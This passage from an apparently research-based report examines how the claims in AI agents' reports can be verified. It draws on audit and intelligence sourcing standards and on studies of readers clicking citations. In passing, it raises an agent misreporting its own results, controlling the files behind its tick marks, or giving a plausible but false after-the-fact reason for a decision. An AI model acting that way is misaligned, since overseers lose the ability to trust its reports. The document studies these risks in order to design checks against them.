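An auditor could leave the sentence nearly as it is, because the detail belongs in the working papers. W3 already contains run 7, but a tick mark for "agrees with the result file" is weak evidence if the agent controls that file. The auditor would probably re-evaluate the saved classifier and add a second tick mark for the result.

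S4, the claim that the warm-up caused the gain, changes much more. Suppose nobody has compared the settings of the two sets of runs. An intelligence analyst could still make a judgment, as long as the gap is visible:

The warm-up likely caused most of the gain. This assumes that the two sets of runs differed only in the warm-up, which nobody has checked. If training was also longer in the second set, that could explain the gain instead. Testing each change alone would help settle the question.

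Confidence in this judgment is low because it depends on an
unchecked assumption.
```

An auditor who could check the assumption would be expected to do so before signing:

```
W6   Cause of the gain, S4

question     Did the two sets of runs differ in anything
             besides the warm-up?
work done    Compared the full diff, settings, test pictures
             and library versions for all ten runs
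result       No other difference found
contrary     None found in the scheduler's list of runs
conclusion   The runs support S4 for this classifier
see also     W2 and W3 (accuracies), W5 (list of runs)
```

If the comparison showed that training was also twice as long, S4 would have to be replaced with the weaker statement that accuracy rose after both changes. The audit version seems the better default for an agent, because comparing ten settings files takes it very little work. The intelligence version suits questions that can't be answered from the available files.

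### How well people follow the rules

Professional rules don't guarantee good evidence. The PCAOB reported that firms had signed their opinions without enough appropriate evidence to support them in 39% of the audits its staff inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. The accounts may still have been right. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

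Grading whether a report meets Directive 203 is also hard. Van Gelder (2019) questioned whether ODNI's rating scale is reliable, valid and efficient. In *Better Together*, published the same year, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues tested a scoring guide based on the directive. Fifteen people used it to rate 64 reports about hypothetical intelligence problems. Even after training, the reliability of individual ratings was poor, but the reliability of averages over several raters was good to excellent. The researchers recommended using at least three raters.

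A standard formula explains why averaging helps. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

```
      k × r
-----------------
1 + (k − 1) × r
```

If one rater has a reliability of 0.4, the average of three raters has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67, assuming their errors are independent. Three runs of the same language model would usually share many errors, so averaging them would improve reliability less. The test also covered the quality of reasoning in general, and people may agree more when they only have to compare a sentence with its source.

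Scientific papers provide a human baseline for that narrower task. Researchers check whether the works a paper cites support what the paper attributes to them. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025), Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas pooled 46 such studies of medical articles and estimated that 16.9% of the citations were wrong. About half of the errors were major, such as citing a work that didn't support the statement at all.

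By comparison, Onweller and colleagues found that between 23% and 61% of citations from leading AI models failed a fact check. People seem to cite more accurately, but the gap is uncertain because the AI test scored each page separately and used a language model as the judge. A system whose links were right 83% of the time would be about as reliable as the medical literature. That is a modest goal, because the system can reopen every file before it publishes.

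### Rules for work done with AI

In December 2024, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued ICS 206-01, a standard for citing open sources that, according to Federal News Network, covers both AI-generated reporting and AI services. Pangea Research explains that analysts must describe an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed. This can include the model version, prompt, settings and known error rates. If a data provider isn't the original source, the citation should also state who created the data and what changed along the way.

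Pangea Research describes this as treating AI tools as sources. That makes sense when a program identifies vehicles in a satellite image, because its output is new information. It would be a mistake for S2. Citing the agent, its version and its prompt would identify what wrote "91.4%", but the evidence is in the result file, so the rule about the most original source should take priority.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from January 2025 that ODNI later amended, is more general. It requires agencies to keep data traceable between an AI system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Where relevant, AI systems must also allow staff to comply with Directives 203 and 206. Recipients should normally learn when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, and staff must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Most of the directive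 doesn't apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

Auditing has changed less. AS 1215 makes no exception for work done with AI, so the experienced outsider must be able to understand that work too. Another PCAOB amendment, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, covers electronic information that a company received from outsiders and passes on to its auditor. The auditor must find out where the information came from and either test whether the company modified it or test the company's controls over it. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council's June 2025 guidance illustrates what auditors should document when they use an AI tool.

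The PCAOB's rule about modified data applies well to the classifier report. The agent resembles the company more than the auditor, because it produced the results, had access to the files and wrote the account of its own success. So its tick marks are only claims. They become useful evidence if separate software performs the checks or somebody independent repeats them.

### What doesn't carry over

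Part of the trust in an auditor's signature comes from what the auditor could lose. Regulators can fine a firm or bar a partner from auditing, and investors can sue. An AI agent has no license or savings to lose, so its signature adds nothing. A person or company has to take responsibility instead, as the intelligence directive on AI requires of staff. But taking responsibility doesn't improve the evidence if the signer has never opened the files.

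An auditor whose records are incomplete can often remember why the team rejected an explanation, and can ask a colleague about a strange figure. An agent that starts a new session has only the files and whatever part of the transcript it receives. If asked why it left out run 12, it may give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The rule against relying on oral explanations should therefore be stricter for agents than for people.

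Software can save every command, file version and failed run while an agent works. No accountant could document a week's work in that detail. The important parts can then be hard to find, so the record needs cross-references and a good summary statement.

Both professions also rely on trained reviewers with access to the evidence. Shareholders read the auditor's opinion but never see the working papers. Directive 206 requires an agency to remove the sourcing information from an intelligence report before releasing it to the public. An AI agent's report may have no such reviewer, which leaves the checking to its readers.

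## How often do readers open the sources?

On the web, people rarely open the sources of an AI answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports on 900 US adults who let an app record their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of their visits to search pages that had one.

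Pew had no direct record of clicks, so it ran every search again in April, collected the links on the first page of results, including up to three from the AI summary, and compared them with the next page the person had visited. This method missed clicks on a fourth source and on sources that had dropped out of the summary by April. If a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted the click towards the summary. The true rate could therefore be somewhat above or below 1%.

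People can also check a summary against an ordinary search result instead of using the summary's links. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same figures and reports that the gap remained after accounting for differences in the type of search. Those differences could have contributed to the gap because long questions produce summaries more often.

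### A baseline from Wikipedia

Wikipedia readers rarely opened sources even before chatbots became popular. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) logged how people used references in the English Wikipedia over four weeks in spring 2019. On articles with at least one clickable reference, readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views. The rate was 0.56% on computers and 0.13% on mobile devices. Of the 24 million different web addresses cited, 93% got no clicks during those four weeks.

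Readers on computers were more willing to take a quick look. In 1.4% of page views, they held the mouse over a footnote number for more than a second, long enough to see the reference in a small box.

The 1% for Google's summaries is higher than Wikipedia's 0.29%, but this is weak evidence that people check AI answers more often. A typical summary in Pew's data had 67 words and at least three sources, all close together. A Wikipedia article can be thousands of words long, and many visitors need only one sentence of it.

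Piccardi and colleagues also left out everyone who edited Wikipedia during the study. Editors are probably the most likely to check a source, and readers who never click still benefit if an editor checked it years ago. Readers of a report that an agent wrote last night don't have this benefit, because no earlier editors have checked its sources.

Many of the clicks probably came from readers looking for more information rather than checking a claim. Piccardi and colleagues compared short and long articles that were similar in topic and popularity, and found that readers clicked on references in 0.68% of views of the short ones and 0.27% of views of the long ones. When the same article grew substantially between autumn and spring, its click rate fell. The researchers conclude that people mostly turn to the references when the article doesn't contain what they are looking for.

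### Chatbot users who had to judge accuracy

People might check sources more often if they're asked to judge whether an answer is right. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked twelve undergraduates to do this with answers from nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They didn't mention the references, so the students could decide whether to use them.

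Hover and click rates stayed below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest engagement, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. The students were still satisfied with most of the answers, and they often agreed with a chatbot without looking at its references.

The paper's main text doesn't specify what the rates are percentages of. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so if 12% is a share of references, the students opened about one source per answer. If it is a share of answers, they opened no sources for about seven out of eight answers. The study covered only twelve students and used mid-2025 versions of the chatbots, so it is best read as a sign that even people with a reason to check sources often don't.

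A better page layout may not get more readers to open the sources. Gayen, Demner-Fushman and Gupta (2025), in *Will Gen Z users look for evidence to verify QA System-generated answers?*, tried several layouts for a system that answers medical questions. Few participants followed the links, whichever layout they had. Those who did made better health decisions, although they may have been more careful to begin with.

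### Researchers using Asta

The best evidence about researchers comes from Asta, a set of AI research tools made by the Allen Institute for AI. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), Haddad, Bareket and colleagues released logs of 258,935 queries and 432,059 clicks and similar actions from users who agreed to share their data between February and August 2025.

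The logs cover two tools. Paper Finder returns a ranked list of papers with a short note on why each one is relevant. ScholarQA writes a report in several sections, with citations. Clicking a citation opens a card with excerpts that support the sentence and a link to the paper's page on Semantic Scholar. A user can therefore compare a sentence with its evidence without leaving the report.

Users followed a link to at least one paper in at least 15% of Paper Finder's lists. Among about 10,000 ScholarQA reports graded by a language model, Haddad and colleagues found that users followed a link in 5.5% of the good ones and 3.9% of the poor ones, which works out at about 5.3% overall. These are percentages of reports, so one click in a report with many citations counts as much as a thorough check.

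The poor reports got fewer clicks, which suggests that users weren't clicking mainly to check doubtful claims, though they may have given up on those reports sooner. The model's grades are also imperfect, since they agreed with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only 74% of the time.

Some users clicked on sources to support a claim they already had rather than to check one, a human form of post-rationalization. About 6% of ScholarQA queries and 8% of Paper Finder queries asked for a source for such a claim. One user, for example, wanted to prove a particular explanation of a brain-wave result. In Paper Finder, these queries were more likely than others to lead to a click on a paper.

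Users opened excerpts in ScholarQA at a 27% higher rate on their fourth query than on their first, but followed links in Paper Finder at a 24% lower rate. These changes are relative, so a rate of 10% would have become 12.7% in ScholarQA and 7.6% in Paper Finder.

Haddad and colleagues suggest that ScholarQA users learn they can verify claims by clicking on sources, while Paper Finder users learn that the list already tells them enough. If they are right about Paper Finder, a user who doesn't click on a source may still have checked the result. Many people also never made a fourth query, so some of the change may come from differences between the people who stayed and those who left.

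Most visits were too short for much checking. The median ScholarQA session lasted 8 minutes, and a report took about 2 minutes to appear. But half of ScholarQA's users returned to an earlier report, typically after several hours, and they may have looked at more of the evidence then.

### What people say they do

In surveys, people report clicking on sources far more often than the logs show. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Reuters Institute, 2025) uses a YouGov survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries. Among those who had seen an AI answer to a search in the previous week, 33% said they always or often click on its links, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey with a similar result, in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through.

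The 33% is a share of people and Pew's 1% is a share of visits, so they could differ even if everyone answered accurately. This explains only part of the gap. Suppose everyone sees the same number of summaries and only the people who said "always" or "often" ever click. They would need to click in just 3% of their visits to produce an overall rate of 1%, and hardly anyone would call that often. The results seem further from web-tracking data than Reuters Institute suggests when it describes them as broadly in line with it.

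Some respondents may have included clicks on the ordinary results below the summary. Counting those clicks would raise Pew's figure to 9% of visits and the rate for the frequent clickers to 27%. The Reuters Institute also warns that people misremember what they did and may give the answer that makes them look good.

Results from the same survey can differ tenfold depending on the denominator. According to Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of all respondents in 27 markets say they always or often click from a chatbot to the original news source. Press Gazette reports the result as 42% of respondents who use chatbots for news. Only 9% of all respondents do, so the two figures are consistent (42% of 9% is 3.8%).

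Researchers admit to some careless habits. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, surveyed researchers about how they handle references and got 94 valid responses:

| Who answered | What they said | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | They copy ready-made reference entries without checking them | 39 of 94 |
| Users of AI tools | They cite papers that an AI suggested without reading them | 13 of 75 |
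| Reviewers of other people's papers | They don't check references thoroughly | 23 of 30 |
| Reviewers of other people's papers | They have never suspected a fake reference | 24 of 30 |

Yet 86.7% also said they verified their citations. Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents exaggerated their diligence. If so, the true numbers may be higher than those in the table. But both answers could be true, because someone could check the references an AI suggests but trust the entries that Google Scholar provides. The sample is also small, and people who answer a survey about citations may care more about them than most.

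Published papers contain evidence of copied citations that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers at three AI conferences that cited a paper about a method called AugMix under the same wrong title. The error may have come from the citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. Anyone who compared the citation with the paper's first page could have noticed the mistake.

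### How unopened citations affect trust

Citations can make an answer seem more trustworthy even when nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer was at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. The citations appeared only as numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see the web address.

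Some participants received "valid" citations, meaning only that they were the top results of a Google search for the finished answer. Others received random citations taken from earlier participants' questions. Even the valid citations therefore had nothing to do with how the chatbot had produced the answer.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. Participants looked at a citation for only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any, so most of the increase in trust came from answers whose citations they did not look at.

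Checking looks much more common by another count, in which 83 of the 197 participants with citations (42%) looked at at least one citation. The share was 25% for people who saw one citation per answer and 58% for those who saw five. Some of that difference may be accidental, since five citation numbers take up more of the screen and the mouse is more likely to cross one. Seeing a web address is also a much weaker check than reading the page.

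Ding and colleagues give only thin evidence for their claim that even random citations raised trust. In their analysis, citations raised the trust rating by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27. Taken at face value, that leaves a gain of only about 0.13 points for random citations. They don't report a direct comparison between all the answers with random citations and all those without any. They found no significant difference in trust between answers whose random citations people had looked at and answers without citations.

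Ding and colleagues also found that people who looked at a citation tended to trust the answer less. This doesn't show that looking lowered their trust, because the researchers randomly assigned the citations but let people choose whether to look at them. People who already doubted an answer had more reason to look. Looking may also have caused the doubt, especially if the address was about something else. Or a strange answer may have led people both to look and to give a low rating. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly choose who must open the source before rating the answer.

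The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey found the opposite relationship. Of the people who trust AI search answers, 46% said they always or often click on the links, compared with 20% of those who distrust them. People may click because they want to know more, or they may come to trust the answers because the sources usually agree with them. In the 2026 survey, 51% of those who click through from a chatbot said they did so to get more detail, which was the most common reason. But chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to click to verify the news.

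Links under all six claims could make the classifier report look well supported before anyone has opened a file. An agent can add such links with almost no effort. Ding and colleagues measured only what people said about short answers to their own questions, so their result may not apply to a manager who has to decide whether to fund a project.

### Why diffs and logs may be different

All these studies looked at links to web pages and scientific papers. None of them recorded how often readers of an agent's report open a diff, a log or a notebook, and that rate could be higher or lower than the rates they found.

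Several things could make readers of these reports check sources more often than web users do. Many Google searches are about minor matters, while a programmer who approves an agent's change may have to repair the damage if it fails. Code-review websites also show the diff close to its description, so a reviewer can compare the two without clicking. And some organisations pay people to check, as the GAO does with its referencers.

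If five colleagues read the same report and each independently has a 5% chance of opening at least one source, the chance that any of them does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In practice the chance may be lower, because each may assume that another has already looked.

Other differences would make checking rarer. A web page is written for readers, but the log of run 9 has 1,063 lines, most of them unrelated to the crash. The files may be on a computer that the reader can't access. Curiosity seems to explain many of the clicks on web sources, and few people would open `run-7.json` out of curiosity. Someone who receives a new batch of reports from several agents every morning also has less time for each one.

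Readers could be checking very little even if the click rate is high. Suppose readers open one source in 5% of reports, and each report has six links, which they are equally likely to choose. The chance that a reader opens a particular link is then less than 1%. One click is enough to check S2, but not S3 or S5.

Companies that host agents' work could use their own logs to measure how often readers open the sources. The most useful figure would be the share of claims for which at least one reader had opened all the evidence. The companies would also need to record what was on the screen and for how long, because a diff that a reviewer scrolls past in two seconds would otherwise count as opened.

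## Do links help readers catch errors?

A reader can open a source and still miss the error in a claim. To test whether links help, researchers have to show people some wrong claims and record whether they reject them. The results so far depend heavily on how much of the checking the display does for the reader.

### A table of the steps behind a number

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with reports much like the classifier report. In its main example, a product manager asks Google's chatbot Gemini where foreign shoppers on mobile phones run into trouble. Gemini analyses records of visits to an online shop and answers that in South Africa, 31.30% of users leave between filling a cart and checking out. The manager can open the Python code behind this figure, but has to piece the calculation together from separate snippets.

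Law and colleagues had the agent build a reference table instead. The agent calls ready-made tools that filter visits or count events, and each cell of the table stores a result together with the steps that led to it. In simplified form, the cell and the link for this claim look like this:

```
steps     keep visits from mobile devices
          keep visits from South Africa
          count four events in order: page view, cart,
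          checkout, purchase
results   a = 67.3%   put an item in the cart
          b = 36.0%   reached the checkout
link      31.3% = a - b
```

When the manager holds the mouse over "31.30%", a panel shows the steps and the subtraction. The panel also shows that 31.3% is a share of all South African mobile visitors. From the sentence alone, a reader could easily have taken it for the share of visitors with something in the cart who left before the checkout, which is about 47% (31.3/67.3).

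The model still writes the number itself and chooses the cells, so either can be wrong. Law and colleagues don't report how often it chooses the right cells.

### Errors marked in red

Two experiments tested the display on 90 people each, all of whom had jobs involving data analysis. Participants rated ten statements about the online shop from -3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw the panel with the steps, a third saw Python code and its output, and the rest saw only the statements. In the first experiment, all ten statements were correct.

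In the second, four were wrong. Two misstated a correct result, for example by turning "1,844 times" into "over 2,000 times". The other two came from an analysis that lacked an age filter, so a figure for visitors of all ages appeared as the figure for people aged 45 to 70.

| Average rating | Panel with steps | Code | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, correct statements | 2.55 | 2.44 | 0.93 |
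| Experiment 2, correct statements | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Experiment 2, wrong statements | -2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |

People without an explanation found the wrong statements slightly more believable than the correct ones, so plausibility was no guide.

The -2.17 is weaker evidence for links than it looks, because the participants had very little to do. The panel was already open, and the wrong claim in the sentence and the part of the panel that contradicted it were both red. The experiment shows that people believe a warning when the evidence is beside it, but not that they would open the panel themselves or find an error that nobody had marked.

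The red marks were also perfectly reliable, since all four errors had one and none of the correct statements did. A real checking program misses some errors, and readers might trust the missed ones more because they aren't marked red.

The code group's results better show how readers respond to unmarked errors. The group averaged 0.03, well below the 1.63 of people who had no explanation, so evidence on the screen did make people more doubtful. But they were still undecided on average, and one participant wrote that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs". About half of the group had little or no programming experience. Another group that saw the panel without any red would have been needed to separate the effect of the steps from that of the colour.

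### Passages, whole documents and explanations

What a link opens also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another got the three paragraphs that shared the most important words with the answer, and a third got a language model's explanation of the answer.

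| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. But overall accuracy is a forgiving measure here, because someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would still be right 70% of the time. The share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from the two rows above it:

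```
wrong answers      accepted - judged correctly + 0.30
accepted       =   ----------------------------------
                                 0.60
```

For the explanation group, this gives (0.865 - 0.808 + 0.30) / 0.60, or about 60%. These people had opened the explanations, because Irons and colleagues dropped a participant's results for any article where the participant had looked at too little of the supporting material. Failure to open the link therefore can't explain why they missed more than half of the errors.

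The test put explanations at a disadvantage in one way. The model that wrote them was prompted to justify the answer, so it often argued for a wrong one, even though participants were told it was a different AI that would check the answer. A model told to look for errors might have helped more.

By the same arithmetic, the group given passages also rejected about 16% of the correct answers. In a report with 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, readers like these would catch about eight errors and wrongly reject about 14 correct claims. For answers that summarised several points, people with the full article did clearly better than people with the explanation. An agent's link under S4, the claim that the warm-up caused the gain, should therefore show the results and settings first, with the agent's own argument below them.

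### Links that people have to click

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) let participants decide whether to open any links. They gave 308 people eight difficult questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional chatbot. Participants didn't know that half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with three web links, some with an explanation, some with both and some with neither.

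Links helped, but most people still agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers. When answers came without an explanation, links lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. When answers came with an explanation, agreement with wrong ones was 82.8% without links and 76.9% with them.

In Kim and colleagues' study, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who had clicked gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the gap may exist because more careful people click more.

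The linked pages were mostly accurate, so they could contradict a wrong answer. An agent that post-rationalizes may give the reader no such chance.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 5,151 American adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some screenshots included source icons or a statement of the chatbot's confidence. These additions changed people's first impressions slightly, but the differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and of incorrect ones at 3.63, although one incorrect answer recommended five times the usual starting dose of a blood-pressure drug. The result provides little evidence about working links, because nobody could open a source in a screenshot,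 but it suggests that people can't reliably find errors by reading the answer alone.

### Links from single phrases

A small study in which the links saved people a search found much stronger results. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) placed AI-written summaries next to the medical notes they summarised. Holding the mouse over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Twenty people answered questions about both texts and had these links for half of the questions.

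When the summary contained an error relevant to the question, people answered correctly 70% of the time with links (28 of 40 answers) and 12.5% without (5 of 40). They were also faster with links, taking 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. Their confidence was about the same either way, so the people without links didn't realise how badly they were doing.

These conditions were close to ideal. Each note fitted next to its summary, and each question directed the reader to the part of the summary with the error, a hint that someone reading an agent's report doesn't get.

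The links didn't necessarily show which passages GPT-4 had used, because it wrote each summary first and then matched its phrases to the note. Doctors judged 129 of 159 links completely correct. A link added afterwards can evidently still help a reader find an error if it leads to a passage that contradicts the claim.

That condition may explain why the symbolic references of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues made checking faster but didn't help people find more errors. Each error in the study was a real value from the wrong field, so the linked number matched the text, and readers had to notice that the field's label didn't fit the sentence. For such errors, the display should show the label as prominently as the value.

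### Why people check some claims and not others

One explanation for this behaviour is that people weigh the cost of a check against what they expect to gain from it. In symbols, a reader checks a claim if

```
p × d × L > c
```

where *p* is the chance, in the reader's opinion, that the claim is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal the error, *L* is the loss it would prevent and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose a reader thinks that S3, the claim about the two means, has a 10% chance of being wrong, that a check would reveal the error 70% of the time, and that the error would waste an hour. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.7 × 60, or 4.2 minutes. Holding the mouse over a number is worth it, but searching the logs for 20 minutes isn't.

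If this account is right, people should check more when checking is easier. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Two evidence documents were one click away in the same window. 64% of participants opened both documents for all eight claims, and only three people never opened any. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links led to outside websites, and people clicked at least one link in only about a quarter of the answers that had them. The tasks also differed, so ease may explain only part of the gap.

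*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared four ways of displaying a chatbot's sources in an experiment where 372 people wrote short essays with the chatbot's help. People who had source cards in a sidebar moved the mouse over them 33 times on average, compared with about 5 times for people who had to unfold a list to see the cards. Some of those movements were surely accidental, since visible cards are easier to hit. Clicks to read a source stayed below one per round of conversation in every group. The display had no significant effect on trust.

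People who saw citations in a sidebar wrote weaker essays than people with the folded list when the chatbot cited few sources, but better ones when it cited many, according to an automatic grader. By the published estimates, the sidebar began to do better at roughly 20 citations. The experiment didn't test whether anyone found errors.

People are also likely to check less when they expect to gain less from checking. The evidence for this is better, because the researchers assigned the explanations at random. In *Show me the evidence*, 83% of participants without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Participants who had an explanation apparently felt less need to look at the evidence.

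Higher stakes should lead to more checking, but the only evidence for this is self-reported. *When Should I Trust This?* surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and 38.9% said they double-check when the subject is important. One person interviewed for the same study said they would probably skip the sources when in a rush.

The account depends on the reader's own estimate of *p*, which may have little to do with where the errors are. This weakness matters for agents' reports. When answers came without an explanation, Kim and colleagues' participants clicked on a source for 28.2% of the right answers and 27.9% of the wrong ones. They may have weighed the effort of checking against the benefit sensibly, but they couldn't tell which answers needed a check.

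It is also better at explaining why people open a source than whether they then find the error. In *Show me the evidence*, by Warren and colleagues, almost everyone looked at some of the evidence, but participants still used the AI's verdict in 35.7% of the cases where it was wrong. The study had no group without evidence, so it isn't clear how much worse people would have done without it.

### How many claims to check

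Most readers won't check every claim, but a few checks can reveal a bad report. Suppose 10% of the claims in a long report are wrong, and a reader picks claims at random and always recognises an error after opening the link. Each check has a 90% chance of finding no error, so the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks is 1 - 0.9ⁿ.

| Random checks | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
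| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 29 | 95% |

Shorter reports need slightly fewer checks. If a report has 50 claims and 5 are wrong, 18 checks are enough for a 90% chance.

Finding no errors in five checked claims is weak evidence that a report is sound. Even if 45% of the claims were wrong, five random checks would find no errors about 5% of the time. With 22 random checks, the same would be true if about 13% of the claims were wrong. Spot checks also miss most errors. If 10 of 100 claims are wrong, 22 checks find about two of them on average. Spot checks mainly help a reader decide whether to trust the report, send it back or check all of it.

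Readers miss some errors when they check statements, and good links save the most work by helping them miss fewer. As a rough illustration, suppose readers recognise errors as often as people answered correctly in the test by Kambhamettu and colleagues. With links, each random check then finds an error 7% of the time (10% × 70%), so a reader needs 32 checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one. Without links, each check finds an error 1.25% of the time, so the reader needs 184. At 1.8 minutes per check with links and 2.9 without, that is about one hour of work compared with almost nine.

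Random checks treat all claims alike, although some errors would do far more damage than others. For four of the claims about the classifier, a reader might make these guesses:

| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Time lost if it is | Expected loss | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2: run 7 reached 91.4% | 5% | 1 hour | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| S4: the warm-up caused the gain | 30% | 40 hours | 12 hours | 1 hour |
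| S5: no evaluation code changed | 10% | 40 hours | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| S6: one run crashed and resumed | 10% | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes |

If a check always catches an error when there is one, S5 is the best place to start. Checking it saves an expected 24 minutes for each minute spent, compared with 12 for S4 and 3 for S2. S6 isn't worth checking. S4 also depends on S5, so if the evaluation code did change, the reader can send the report back without spending an hour on S4. A reader who picked two of the four claims at random would pick both S4 and S5 only one time in six.

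Important claims may also be wrong more often, so checking them would catch more errors. In the Kosmos reports, 8 of the 19 statements that combined several findings were inaccurate. At that rate, a reader who checked five such statements would have a 93% chance of finding at least one error.

A reader who checks only the important claims learns little about the rest. For a long report, it seems best to check every claim that the reader's decision depends on and a random sample of the others. The reader should keep the two sets of results separate, because only the random sample gives a fair estimate of how many of the remaining claims are wrong.

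### What unread links are worth

One could argue that most links do harm, because readers open few of them and unopened links can still raise trust, while a report without links at least looks unverified. Kim and colleagues found some support for this. When a chatbot's answer was wrong and had no explanation, links raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although only 31.8% of those answers were right.

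Links can help even if the reader doesn't open them all, because a program can follow every link and tell the reader where to look. Suppose a report contains 100 numbers, 10 of them unsupported, and the program has the error rates measured for Claude Opus 5.5 as a verifier of reported numbers. It would flag about six of the unsupported numbers and four or five supported ones. A reader who opened those 11 links would find about six errors, compared with about one in 11 random checks. Law and colleagues' second experiment suggests that people believe such flags when the evidence appears beside them.

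Spot checks also require a link for every claim, even if the reader opens only five, because a random sample could include any claim.

Both arguments can be right, because the harm comes from readers who take a link as proof that somebody checked the claim. A report could avoid some of this harm by stating next to each link whether a program has compared it with the claim, a person has opened it, or neither. These labels could also mislead, because about four of the ten unsupported numbers in the example would pass the program's check.

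Some links become useful only when something goes wrong. If somebody discovers in March that the evaluation program has had a bug since December, they can search the links for the affected versions and find every claim that needs correcting, even in reports whose links nobody had opened. Without the links, they would have to reread all the reports and work out where each number came from, possibly after the agent's files were gone.
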